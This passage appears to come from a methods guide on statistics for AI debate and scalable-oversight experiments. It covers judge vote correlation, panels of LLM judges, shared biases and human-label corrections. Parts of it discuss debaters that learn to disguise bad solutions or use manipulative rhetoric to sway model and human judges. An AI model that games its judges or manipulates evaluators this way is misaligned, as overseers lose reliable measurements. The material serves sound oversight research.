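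The last column shows the ceiling for any number of votes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the same ceiling for language models that attempted coding problems repeatedly. The correlations between attempts ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, so unlimited repetition would cut the standard error by 23% at the lowest correlation and by less than 3% at the highest.

Votes on one transcript have a design effect, just as contests on one question do. With 300 contests, eight votes on each and a correlation of 0.8 between votes on the same transcript, the standard error is 2.6 points, rather than the 1.0 point that 2,400 independent votes would give. Calculating the standard error from the 300 transcripts' average votes gives the right figure.

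Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes nearly all its votes on a transcript identical, but it doesn't make the win rate more accurate. A transcript that would otherwise split the votes 55 to 45 now counts as a sure win or a sure loss.

### A new vote or a new contest

The best number of votes depends on what a transcript costs. If producing one costs C times as much as a vote, the most precise win rate for a given budget comes from

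k = √(C × within/between) votes per transcript.

When two debaters each write one short argument in each of three rounds, C might be about 6. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 1.2 votes per debate, so the experimenter should collect one vote per debate and run more debates. Two best-of-32 debaters like those of Khan and colleagues write 192 drafts over three rounds, which makes C at least 192. At the same correlation, about seven votes per debate would then be worthwhile. If the correlation is 0.2, eight votes per debate is best even when C is only 16.

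Evidence from human labels also favours new items over repeated ones. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated ways of allocating a fixed labelling budget and found that spreading it over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 cases. On three datasets, a second extra label on an item improved predictions of the other annotators' labels less than half as much as the first. The goal was to predict how a whole panel would label many items, so the result applies only loosely to win rates.

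If an experimenter has 120 puzzles and can't get more, the players can debate each one again. This averages out luck in the arguments as well as in the votes, but the differences between puzzles remain.

Extra votes help much more when two players are compared on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the variance split to the difference between two models' scores on each question. Much of the between-question variance cancels in that difference, because a question that is hard for one player is usually hard for the other, while the noise from the two sets of votes adds up. Suppose the vote correlation is 0.8 and the two players' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. The difference then has a between-question variance of 0.04 and a within-question variance of 0.10. Using eight votes instead of one cuts its standard error by 39%,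 compared with 9% for one player's win rate. Late checkpoints of the same model are likely to be this similar, so repeated votes are more useful for comparing them than for measuring either one alone.

### Averaging and majority voting

The experimenter can score a contest by the share of votes that Alice wins or by which side wins the majority. Averaging the votes estimates the same win rate as a single vote, but more precisely, while majority voting changes the win rate itself. If each vote on a transcript has a 60% chance of going to Alice, she wins about 73% of nine-vote majorities. Neither player has improved, but her lead over Bob grows from 70 Elo points to 176.

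How much a majority vote changes the win rate depends on how correlated the votes are. Alice can also have a 60% win rate because she clearly wins 60% of the debates and clearly loses the others, in which case a majority vote changes nothing. In a standard model of correlated votes with a correlation of 0.8, a majority of nine votes would raise her win rate from 60% to only 60.2%. Two studies that report majority verdicts from different numbers of votes may therefore find different win rates for the same players, and a reader can't convert one result into the other without knowing the correlation.

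Majority voting also distorts the exploitability gap. Suppose a new Bob reduces Alice's chance of winning each vote by 5 points on every transcript. Her chance of winning a nine-vote majority drops by 11 points if her chance per vote falls from 60% to 55%, but by only half a point if it falls from 90% to 85%. Kenton and colleagues reward Alice with her share of eight votes, so a check on whether that training has converged should average the votes too.

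Majority voting has an advantage over averaging when the aim is to recover the reference verdict. Random reversals pull every win rate towards 50%, and averaging doesn't correct this because the average of many votes has the same expected value as a single vote. Taking the majority can correct it. A judge that independently reverses 20% of its votes has a J of 0.6, but the majority of nine votes is right 98% of the time and has a J of 0.96. That would more than halve the number of contests needed to detect a gap. The gain depends on the reversals being independent. If the judge misreads the same 20% of transcripts every time, J stays at 0.6 however often it votes.

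### The jury theorem

The general argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

Language-model judges can fail the first premise, that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B judge the 419 LLMBar answer pairs, which are hard by design. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three votes 47.5%, and the majority of five 48.2%. Going from one vote to five gained about eight pairs. Five independent votes, each with 46.3% accuracy, would have produced a correct majority only 43% of the time, because majority voting amplifies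 a tendency to be wrong.

A judge with good average accuracy can still be wrong more often than right on some transcripts. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on 70% of transcripts and 10% of the time on the other 30%. A single vote is then right 66% of the time. Taking the majority of nine votes raises that to 70%, and more votes can't raise it further because the majority is already almost always wrong on the other 30%. Repeated voting shows which answer the judge favors on each transcript, so its accuracy approaches the share of transcripts on which the judge favors the correct answer.

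The second premise fails more clearly. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. On LLMBar the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. When they predicted each jury's accuracy by assuming independence, they were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs. They also made predictions that gave each pair its own probability of a correct vote, with the spread of those probabilities set by the measured correlation. These were typically off by 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 points on PandaLM, and never by as much as 2.

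The table applies their second model to a judge that is right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation | Accuracy of a five-vote majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 76.5% |
| 0.7 | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

Four extra votes would raise accuracy by well under one percentage point at the correlations that Yang and colleagues measured. Their judges compared finished answers, but votes on a long debate might vary more because the judge has more arguments to weigh. An experimenter can check this by collecting a second vote on a few hundred debate transcripts.

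### Panels of different judges

One remedy for a judge that keeps repeating its own mistakes is to use several different models. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed panels of smaller models from different families in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed a single large judge, was less biased towards its own members' outputs and cost less than a seventh as much.

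A mixed panel dilutes a bias that only one member has. If one of three judges gives a related player the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues found on average, and the other two are neutral, averaging their votes reduces the lift to 2.2 points. Relying on a single judge is also risky when judges differ widely. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same calls on a range of qualities. On average, only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between the calls, though for sentiment it was 74%.

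Judges from different companies nevertheless make many of the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries, like repeated votes from one model, were less accurate than independence would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall for nine models from seven families. The measure is the number of effective votes,

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

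where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is the number of judges divided by the design effect. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring it above 2.6.

Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. On MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. On AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench, the better of two answers.

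| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key, and a panel at least protects against choosing a bad one. The first three tasks also include many sentences on which people disagree. The answer key for those tasks is the most common of 100 human labels, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

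Agreement within the panel was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been with independent judges. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Kohli tried several remedies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the panel's score on MNLI by 0.2 points. A method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered the score by 1.3 points.

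A larger panel of 32 judges did no better on the same three language tasks, giving between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes (Li, Yu and Li, 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*). Li, Yu and Li also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, which matters when the reference verdict is the share of people who would side with Alice. By that measure, the panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people on the language tasks. A different panel of 32 judges was equivalent to about 1.5 people on a set of possibly toxic comments.

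The same study contains the best recent argument for choosing judges by how differently they err. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed up to two substitutions. In all eight cases they found a panel that was both more accurate and more varied, with accuracy gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. Evidently, a weaker judge that makes different errors can be more useful than another strong one. However, they chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the best of several thousand candidates will look better than it is. Some of these small gains could disappear on new items.

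### A panel that judged debates

Most of this evidence comes from short texts, but Prasad and Nguyen used a panel on 60 full debates. The panel had six judges, made up of two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model. Each judge named a winner and gave a confidence score, and the side with the higher total confidence won. A trial on six debates had suggested that a panel was much more reliable than a single judge.

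In the full experiment, the judges were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates (38.3%). One judge dissented in 11 debates and two in 19, and the remaining seven split three to three. The same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. Prasad and Nguyen didn't use the panel's verdicts for their main findings because the panel leaned heavily towards Opposition and they had no human verdicts to check it against.

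The judges' disagreement alone was not a good reason to drop the panel. In the published splits, two randomly chosen judges disagreed about 30% of the time, which implies a vote correlation of about 0.4 if the votes overall were close to even. Averaging six such votes halves the variance of a win rate, so the 60 debates would have been as informative as 120 with one vote each. The judges' votes were less redundant than Yang and colleagues' repeated votes, and the extra votes would have been less useful if the judges had agreed more.

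The lean towards Opposition is a more serious problem, and averaging the votes of six judges could not remove it if all six shared it. Without a reference verdict, a unanimous panel looks better than a divided one, even when the unanimous panel is wrong and the divided one is right on average.

### Judges that confer

Discussion between judges can make their verdicts more sensitive to the order of the answers, though it might also correct errors that voting can't. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model score two answers, a second model criticise its judgment, and the first reconsider. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that should not matter, such as swapping the answers. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge, 77% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap before any discussion, and 59% did after one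 round with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic. Further rounds recovered little of the loss.

Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. Some of the drop may be noise, since their measure counts a changed verdict in either direction and their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, but the verdicts became less dependable either way. Having another model read several independent judgments worked better. Bias fell when that model wrote its own verdict after reading them all, but was about the same as for a single judge when it picked one of them.

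Yang and colleagues report a much more favourable result for discussion. When Qwen3-1.7B discussed the LLMBar pairs with the far stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But their program recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. The rise may therefore reflect both persuasion and better formatting of verdicts in later rounds.

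### Biases that votes cannot remove

Averaging several judges' scores divides one judge's bias by the number of judges only if the other judges don't share it. Soumik's five judges had length-bias scores that differed in sign and averaged +0.18, well below the highest, +0.44. Their formatting-bias scores averaged +0.53, because four of the five, from three different companies, strongly preferred headings and lists. A panel of these judges would therefore cancel much of the length bias but keep most of the formatting bias.

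Shared human taste doesn't fully explain the preference for formatting. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the higher judge rates are hard to attribute to chance.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two debaters are equally good, but only one uses headings and bold text, and each of five judges independently has an 80% chance of voting for that debater. The majority will then favour that debater 94% of the time. A larger panel would move the win rate even further from the correct 50%.

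The wording of the judge's prompt has a similar effect, because it influences every vote taken under that prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompt wording among the sources of variance in a model's scores. If equally sensible wordings typically move a win rate by 3 points, an experiment with only one wording keeps that 3-point uncertainty however many votes or contests it includes, whereas averaging over four wordings would halve it.

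An experimenter who has the budget for eight votes therefore gains more by varying the conditions than by repeating them. Two judges, two prompts and two orders of the debaters make eight combinations, which cost about as much as eight votes from one combination if the judges are similarly priced. Averaging the votes balances the order and reduces the effect of each prompt's and judge's quirks. The result is then a win rate under a mixture of judges, which is better suited to comparing players than to checking whether training has converged under the one judge that supplied the reward.

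Combining votes does not remove errors that all the votes share, and researchers cannot detect those errors from the votes alone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score the diagnoses of ten models. The three judges agreed so closely that taking their median instead of their mean offered no clear advantage. Yet they were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts, which the researchers discovered only by comparing the judges' scores with 300 expert scores.

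## Human spot checks and statistical correction

To find errors that all the judges share, an experimenter can ask a person to check some of the verdicts. A small check detects only high error rates. If the person agrees with the judge on all 50 verdicts, the judge's error rate could still be 6%, because a judge that errs that often would pass such a check about once in 22 times. When the checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free checks.

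Even a 6% error rate can matter if the errors favour one side. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the reference verdict on a share r of contests can overstate or understate a win rate by up to 1 − r. At 94% agreement, each player's win rate could be off by 6 percentage points and the gap between two players by 12. Agreement alone would guarantee the correct ranking of two players 2 points apart only if it exceeded 99% for both.

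One-sided errors are likely when the players know more than the judge. Suppose a judge marks 100 two-choice questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. One player gets the same 80 right plus 10 others, and another gets the same 80 plus 15. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. The first player therefore scores 90%, which matches its true accuracy, but the second scores 85% when its true accuracy is 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when every player correctly answers all the questions the judge does. A debate should help, since a critic can show the judge where its own answer went wrong, but the experimenter still has to measure how much it helps.

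Human labels, meaning a trusted person's verdicts on some of the contests, are more useful for correcting the win rate than for certifying the judge, because a judge with a high agreement score can still produce false differences. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and by convention 0.81 counts as almost perfect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a significant difference between equally good conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

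### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The oldest correction inverts the formula that links the true win rate to the measured one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and awards Alice 63% of contests, her corrected win rate is (0.63 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 55%.

The experimenter has to estimate q1 and q0 from the checked contests, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as

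[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J².

Here n is the number of contests with only a judge's verdict, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of checked contests that the person scored as wins and losses for Alice. Suppose she has 300 unchecked contests and 200 checked ones, and the person scored 110 of the checked ones as wins for her. The raw 63% has a 95% margin of about 5.5 points, while the corrected 55% has a margin of 12.6 points. Having the judge score an unlimited number of further contests would reduce the corrected margin to 8.8 points, and only more human labels could reduce it further.

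Because the formula divides by J, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the win rate when J is low. The formula can also give impossible results. With the same judge, it corrects a measured win rate of 25% to −8%, so either the estimates are off or the assumed error rates don't apply.

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 unchecked verdicts and 200 checked ones. The corrected intervals, though wide, contained the true win rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected ones almost never did, except near the few win rates at which the judge's errors cancel. They also applied the method to Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and users' votes as the reference. When they used 10% of the comparisons to estimate the error rates, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

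### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to make them more precise. Its name is prediction-powered inference (PPI), and it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In its general form,

corrected win rate = human average on checked contests + λ × (judge's average on unchecked contests − judge's average on checked contests).

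The bracket measures how unusual the checked contests were. Suppose people award Alice 57% of 200 checked contests, and the judge awards her 64% of the same contests but 63% of the unchecked ones. By the judge's verdicts, the checked contests favoured Alice by 1 point more than the unchecked ones. The original version sets λ to 1 and gives 57 + (63 − 64) = 56%. PPI++, a tuned version, chooses λ to minimise the variance. For the judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, λ would be about 0.6 and the estimate 56.4%.

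If the judge's verdicts carry no information, λ falls to zero and the result is just the human average. The table shows how much this matters, assuming a true win rate of 55%, 200 randomly chosen human labels, unlimited judge verdicts, and equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge's J | 95% margin, Rogan–Gladen | 95% margin, tuned PPI | 95% margin, human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 6.9 points |
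| 0.6 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

With a J of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one from human labels alone. Near a 50% win rate, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J above about 0.71 before the correction improves on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough for the correction to help, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

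In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues prove that even untuned PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that, for win-or-loss verdicts, tuned PPI is as precise as any correction based on the same data can be. An experimenter with fresh labels for every player therefore has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen, whose advantage is that it can reuse old labels.

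### What a human label is worth

The gain from PPI depends on ρ, which here is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For win-or-loss verdicts, this is the Matthews correlation coefficient. With n labels among N contests in total, the labels are worth

n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited and the correlation is 0.7, each human label is worth 1/(1 − 0.49), or about two. For the judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the correlation is about 0.62 and each label is worth 1.6.

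Most of the reduction in human labels comes from the first few thousand judge verdicts. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives the example of a study that needs the precision of 200 human labels and uses a judge whose squared correlation with human labels is 0.7. With 2,000 judge verdicts, the study needs 65 human labels. Unlimited verdicts would lower that only to 60.

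Arawjo recommends a judge with a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which made each human label worth about 1.5 labels in simulations, and advises against using one below 0.2. The formula also seems accurate in practice. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compared the theoretical savings with the number of labels actually needed for 80% power on six datasets, and the two were highly correlated.

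Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. In scalable oversight, the judge is usually the weaker model. Kenton and colleagues' judge, for example, was weaker than the trained Alice, so the limit would apply unless Bob's critiques made the judge considerably more accurate.

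### Labels for a 2-point gap

With human labels alone, detecting a 2-percentage-point gap between two players takes about 9,800 labels per player, the same number as for independent verdicts. With unlimited verdicts from the judge as well, detecting the same gap takes 1 − ρ² times as many human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

| Design for detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power | Human labels per player |
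|---|---|
| Different questions, no judge | 9,800 |
| Different questions, correlation of 0.6 | 6,270 |
| Different questions, correlation of 0.7 | 5,000 |
| Different questions, correlation of 0.9 | 1,860 |
| Same questions, 10% truly discordant, no judge | 1,960 |
| Same questions, with a judge that is wrong 20% of the time at random | 1,760 |

Giving both players the same questions saves far more than using the judge does. In that design, the judge must predict the difference between the two players on each question, and its independent errors on the two transcripts obscure most of the signal. In the last row, the squared correlation is 0.36 for a single verdict but only 0.10 for the difference.

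Distinguishing one player's 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,500 human labels if the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with those labels. At 90% power, Lee's formula gives about 6,600 human labels without a judge, and a judge with the same correlation would reduce that to about 3,400.

The 5,000 labels per player in the table come to 10,000 for two players, more than the 6,476 human judgements Khan and colleagues collected over their whole project, including training. Participants in the detective-story experiment described below received $4.50 per 15-minute session. At that rate, with one label per session, 10,000 labels would cost $45,000 and take 2,500 hours. A few hundred labels can correct a large bias, but they can't establish a 2-point difference between players unless the judge is excellent or the players face the same questions and usually get the same result.

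### When the error rates change

Both corrections can fail if the checked contests differ from the ones they are meant to correct. Suppose an experimenter labels contests from an early checkpoint of Alice whose true win rate is 50%. The judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 gives her 60%, so PPI with λ = 1 subtracts 10 points. A later checkpoint has a true win rate of 75%, and the judge also gives it 75%. With the old labels, PPI would report 65%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 75%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the win rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

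The judge's error rates will probably change during training. Suppose the later Alice still deserves to win only 50% of the time but has learned to disguise bad solutions, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Her measured win rate rises from 60% to 70%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, if it still uses the old error rates, gives a rise from 50% to 67%. It enlarges a false improvement of 10 percentage points to almost 17 because it divides the change in the measured rate by J.

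In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, error rates measured at the start of the run would have been wrong by the end.

Fiedler tested shared error rates on the biology questions, where the judge, Mistral Large, had ranked Gemma 3 12B below Qwen 2.5 7B although Gemma was more accurate. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's solutions and 0.09 on Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed nearly the same pattern, with 0.53 on Qwen's and 0.18 on Gemma's. The table compares the corrections for Mistral Large on biology and on mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, and gives Gemma's lead in points with 95% intervals.

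| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Sharing error rates made the already wrong estimates worse in both subjects, and the intervals excluded the true values. Using separate error rates removed this overconfidence, but the biology interval was so wide that it was almost uninformative. Tuned PPI did best, but its biology estimate was still about three times the true lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

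The mathematics result is more worrying for debate experiments, because checkpoints late in training are also nearly tied. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. An experimenter could reasonably have concluded that the error rates were similar enough to use one set for both models. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with the difference and its interval, but treats a small difference as only weak reassurance.

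An exploitability test also changes the opponent. A Bob trained to beat a frozen Alice may win by misleading the judge, and labels from Alice's contests with the old Bob would not show this. So the experimenter needs new labels for each pair of players.

### Human labels have errors too

A correction can only recover the verdicts people would have given. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested how easily rhetoric can move those verdicts. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect chosen because readers had often found them guilty. Each side spoke three times. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style while the other kept its speeches from the version without manipulation.

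The manipulated side used one of four styles, repeating an early framing to anchor the judge, relying on logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon or writing at greater length. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker was chosen by 67% of participants when using manipulation, and the second speaker by 50%. The estimates for individual styles of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant, since each came from only a fraction of the participants. The experiment is good evidence that manipulation works on people, but it doesn't show which kind works best.

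Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. This screening probably made the effect larger than it would be for unselected manipulations. But a debater trained against a model judge goes through a similar selection, so the screened debates may resemble what training would produce. The interval also doesn't cover variation between stories, and there were only four stories.

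Only 30% of participants identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the style it used. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but too few people spotted the manipulation for this to offer much protection.

The participants' accuracy is also discouraging. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong, which gives a J of only 0.04. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 63% and 41% as an order effect. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and some of the gap may come from the stories.

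Khan and colleagues' human judges did much better. They chose the correct answer in 88% of debates, compared with 78% when a single model argued for an assigned answer. Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people over several weeks and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The judges also had a tool that showed which quotations were genuine. The detective-story participants had one practice round and no such tool, and faced a suspect picked to be tempting. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the gap, but an experimenter shouldn't assume a 12% error rate for people hired for 15 minutes.

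If the 12% error rate were the same for wins and losses, these trained judges would have a J of 0.76. A 2-point gap under the answer key would then shrink to about 1.5 points in their verdicts, and detecting it would take 1.7 times as many labels. Human error rates can also differ between players. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had misjudged, they found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer. Judges would presumably have made fewer errors with better debaters.

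Suppose a late checkpoint has learned one of the manipulative styles and an early one has not. If the two were evenly matched, human labels might overstate the late checkpoint's win rate by 8.6 points, four times the gap the experimenter wants to detect. PPI would reproduce that error, and its confidence interval would narrow around the biased estimate as more labels were collected.

The best protection is to give the human checker more information than the judge gets. In a debate over a hidden story, a label from someone who has read the story is much more useful than one from someone who has seen only the debate. Instructions about what to look for may also help. Among participants who read detective stories, those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, although more careful readers may have been more likely to mention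 such evidence.

### Which contests to check

The person doing the spot checks should check a random sample of contests, because checking only those on which the judges disagree would miss unanimous errors. Kohli's nine judges sometimes made such errors. Keeping only the labels that people are sure of causes a similar problem. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, but that confidence threshold excluded 35% of the questions, presumably the harder ones.

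Experimenters can sample unevenly if they set the probabilities in advance and weight the labels to match. Kim calculates that checking more contests where the judge is unreliable saves up to 12.9% of the labels when the judge's squared correlation is 0.8 on one kind of item and 0.1 on another. The saving falls to little more than 2% when those values are 0.6 and 0.3. Lee proves that, for human comparisons, no allocation does substantially better than sampling question types in proportion when all types are about equally informative. Simple random sampling is easier to get right and usually needs few extra labels.

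Each player, or each checkpoint, needs its own sample. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition and sets a minimum of 15. When both players answer the same questions, the person should label both transcripts for every question in the sample. The sample should exclude contests used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge will look more accurate on those than it is elsewhere.

Arawjo gives an example with artificial scores for two writing styles, in which the plainer style is truly 1.5 points better out of 25 and the judge favors longer text. The judge's scores agreed closely with the human scores overall but put the plainer style 0.08 points behind. This error can be corrected without anyone suspecting a length bias. Using a separate sample of 15 human labels for each style, the correction moved the estimate to 1.43 points ahead, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

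The person labelling should not see the judge's verdict or know which checkpoint wrote the transcript. Suppose the judge gives Alice 63% when she deserves 55%, and a person who sees the verdicts adopts the judge's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The human average is then 59%, so comparing the judge with the human labels shows a bias of 4 percentage points instead of 8.

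Human labels are still needed after balancing the order of the debaters. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders and found that the judges' preferences could still differ from people's after correcting for position. Their method starts from the preferences the judges share and lets human comparisons override them where the two conflict.

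Experimenters who add human labels in batches and stop once the result looks clear need confidence intervals that account for this stopping rule, just as they do when adding contests. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such intervals and uses the judge's verdicts to help choose which items people check next.

A small number of human labels is more useful on a few checkpoints than spread across all of them. With 600 labels spread over 20 checkpoints, each checkpoint gets 30, and if the judge's correlation with human labels is 0.7, each corrected win rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Dividing the same 600 labels between one early and one late checkpoint would measure the change between them to within about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a judge that has become much easier to fool during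 training, but not to tell whether the last few checkpoints improved.
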